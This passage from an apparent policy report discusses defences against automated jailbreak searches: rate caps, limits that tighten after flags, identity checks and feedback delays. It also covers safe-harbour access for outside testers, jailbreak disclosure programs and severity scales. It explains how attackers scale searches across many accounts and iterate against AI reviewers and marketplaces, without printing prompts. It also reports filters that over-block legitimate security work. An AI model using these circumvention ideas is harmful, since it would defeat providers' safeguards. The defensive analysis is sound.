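| Limit on edits to listings and tool descriptions | Sellers and tool makers testing drafts on the live site | Anyone correcting a mistake or updating a product |

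Tightening limits after flags hinders long jailbreak searches far more than a flat cap does. Suppose one attempt in ten raises a flag and the provider closes an account at its fifth flag. The 660,000-call search would then use up about 13,200 accounts, compared with 22 under the flat cap. Almost nobody could get that many accounts, though the largest network Anthropic found had more.

After an account's fifth flag, the provider could cut its limit from 1,000 calls a day to 20 until a person reviews it. A search of 10,000 calls on one account would then take about 500 days instead of 10. Closing accounts automatically would be unfair to honest users who collect flags. Under the lower limit, they would lose most of a day's work, or perhaps several days' if the reviewers are slow, but keep their accounts. A jailbreaker who needs only 20 calls usually finishes before the fifth flag, so this rule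 doesn't stop short searches either.

The rule also has to apply to the right person. OpenAI's limits cover organizations and projects, not individual users, so a company whose app serves thousands of people has to set its own limits for each user. OpenAI advises its customers to set daily, weekly or monthly limits and to cut off or review users who exceed them. Google's *Rate limits and quotas* describes a per-user limit that app developers can set on top of their project's quota. Neither helps unless the app's developer turns it on.

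Identity checks make it harder for one person to use many accounts, since a person can buy 22 accounts much more easily than 22 identities. They can also help some honest users. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it blocked penetration testing (authorized attempts to break into a system) and exploit development until it could better restrict them to "known good actors". With a working identity check, a provider could let security professionals do this work and keep blocking it for everyone else.

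CNAS lists identity verification as one possible response to a serious jailbreak, alongside patching the flaw and cutting off public access. Verification seems sensible because requiring it only for risky subjects would not affect most customers. But like any safeguard at a single provider, it mainly guards against misuse of abilities that no other provider offers.

### Slowing the other three settings

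Delayed feedback works differently from a cap because extra accounts don't easily get around it. In an adaptive search, each round depends on the result of the last one, so

minimum time = number of rounds × delay

Yang and colleagues' review loop needs an initial set of reviews and then up to eight more. If a conference's reviewer took a week to return each set, the loop would take up to nine weeks, which is probably longer than an author has before the deadline. A fixed list of attempts, like FAR.AI's, would involve only one wait, because nobody revises the list along the way.

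A marketplace can use the same idea by publishing tool usage figures once a month. The ten-round search of Sneh and colleagues would then take ten months. But most of its gain came with the first revision, and someone can copy a sentence of praise without any feedback.

Chatbots can't sensibly delay their answers, because honest users want them right away. They can give less informative refusals, which would have denied the hacker in the Mexican case a useful explanation of what looked suspicious. But then people whom a filter refuses by mistake don't learn how to rephrase their questions either.

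A conference that runs its own AI reviewer could allow each paper one set of three reviews. An author could still do a single rewrite, but not the full loop, which gained more than four times as much. The loop left tables, figures, equations and numbers unchanged, so the conference could easily recognize resubmissions by matching those and ignoring the prose.

An author can get around a limit on repeat reviews by practicing on another model. About 60% of the gain carried over to a different reviewer, so such an author would lose the other 40% if the conference keeps its reviewing model secret. Honest authors would also lose some useful criticism, which matters most to those without experienced colleagues to ask.

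Limits on edits have a similar weakness. If a shop allowed one edit a week, a tree search that tries about 37 drafts to improve a product's rank would take more than eight months, but a single combined rewrite does nearly as well and needs only one edit. A shop that adopts such a limit should exempt prices, stock and safety warnings, because a wrong price left up for a week also hurts customers. For listings and tools, checking what the text claims seems a better use of the operator's effort than counting how often it changes.

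### Honest users and outside testers

Some of these drawbacks already affect people who use AI for legitimate security work. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" around Fable 5's filters, which block some probably harmless requests to be more certain of stopping harmful ones. This margin is wider than it was for earlier models. The company expects to allow many requests for low-risk work, such as scanning public systems, but still blocks "a large fraction" of them.

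The limits are a bigger problem for outside safety testers, because their work is the very behavior the limits are meant to stop. FAR.AI tried 1,500 combinations on at least 8 requests in each of five domains, or at least 60,000 attempts per model. This would have taken at least two months per model on one account with a cap of 1,000 calls a day. A rule that closes accounts after five flags might have made it impossible.

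Tighter access rules can also burden independent testers. After the copying campaigns, Anthropic strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programs and startups, which it called the routes most often exploited for fraudulent accounts. This is a reasonable response, but it makes access harder for the people most likely to test a model without a large company behind them.

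In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that such testers also have nowhere safe to report what they find. Developers' usage policies forbid probing for harmful outputs. Many companies promise not to pursue researchers who report ordinary security flaws, but their programs for reporting such flaws often exclude jailbreaks, so it is unclear whether the promise covers jailbreak reports.

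By their account, only OpenAI and Anthropic offer any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both companies run bounty programs for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and researchers must apply to join. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement that bars them from discussing their findings without permission, even after a fix. The agreement also doesn't clearly allow them to warn another developer whose model has the same weakness. Anthropic's newer program for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 pays nothing but is more open. Anyone can submit without signing a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic.

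Reports to other companies may get no substantive response. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed the company now called SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Google has argued that disclosure programs don't suit jailbreaks because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several fields. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this, pointing to methods that use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks.

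They want four changes from developers now:

- agreements that keep full prompts and harmful outputs secret but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and inform governments and other affected developers
- a published standard for judging severity, ideally with an independent appeal
- reporting channels that stay open all year and cover many kinds of harm
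- regular sharing of jailbreaks and fixes between companies

Later, an independent clearinghouse would check researchers' identities, grade their reports, give every affected company a limited time to fix the problem, and publish how long fixes take. The CERT Coordination Center has coordinated such reports in computer security since 1988. In July 2026 researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI flaws into the center's process.

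Both authors would benefit from these changes. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, and Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers. Their case is still strong because outside testers find things that developers and fixed lists miss. They mention a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. FAR.AI had tried 1,500 combinations on that model and found no universal jailbreak.

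The best argument against protected access is that attackers will ask for it. The hacker who attacked Mexican government systems claimed to be working for a bug bounty, and the copying campaigns exploited security research accounts. These cases are a good reason to base protection on a verified person and an agreed purpose instead of a claim typed into the chat, but they don't justify having no protection.

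The proposals also deal mostly with what happens after someone has found a jailbreak, but testers who work by trial and error need permission before they start. A research account could have a higher cap and be exempt from automatic closure, provided it had a named holder and full logging. The UK AI Security Institute already ran its automated search on accounts exempt from bans. Providers would give up little by extending similar terms to vetted independent testers, since they could still inspect every call and withdraw the exemption.

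### Grading what gets through

Limits and reports are more useful if a provider can tell which jailbreaks need an urgent response. The Frontier Model Forum's proposed severity scale, which Ferreira reported on November 10, 2026, takes into account how easy a jailbreak is to deploy. This is separate from how hard it was to find, since a wording that took 660,000 calls to find may take one message to use.

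Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it published when it restored access to Fable 5, comes closer to counting that work. It runs from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The level depends on four scores:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of task it works on
- how much effort and skill it takes to turn it into a working attack
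- how easily an attacker could obtain it, which Anthropic calls discoverability

If the first score is 0, the jailbreak rates 0 regardless of its other scores. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw, made public in December 2021, in widely used software. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw before then would have been serious. The same jailbreak would rate 0 today, because every scanner already detects Log4Shell.

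A jailbreak gets the full score for discoverability if it is public, and zero if it takes months of specialist work to find or a trusted reporter keeps it secret. This makes sense for predicting how soon attackers will have the technique, but it combines whether the technique is known with how hard it is to find. A leak can make a technique public overnight without changing the work needed to rediscover it, which stays the same until the model or the available tools change.

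Specialist time is also an awkward measure for automated searches. Someone who already has the program can run a search of 660,000 calls for a few hundred dollars with little further effort. A more informative record would list the calls to the target model, accounts, dollars and expert hours that the finder used, including failed attempts. A provider could then compare those numbers with its own limits. A lower cap won't prevent another search that takes only 20 calls, so the provider has to fix the weakness itself. For a search that takes 660,000, tighter limits on flagged accounts could give the provider time to make the fix.

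Governments could collect the same numbers. CNAS proposes that two US agencies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, receive reports of new jailbreaks, reproduce each attack and its variants, and test them on other companies' models. The agencies would already be making the attempts, so they would only need to count them.
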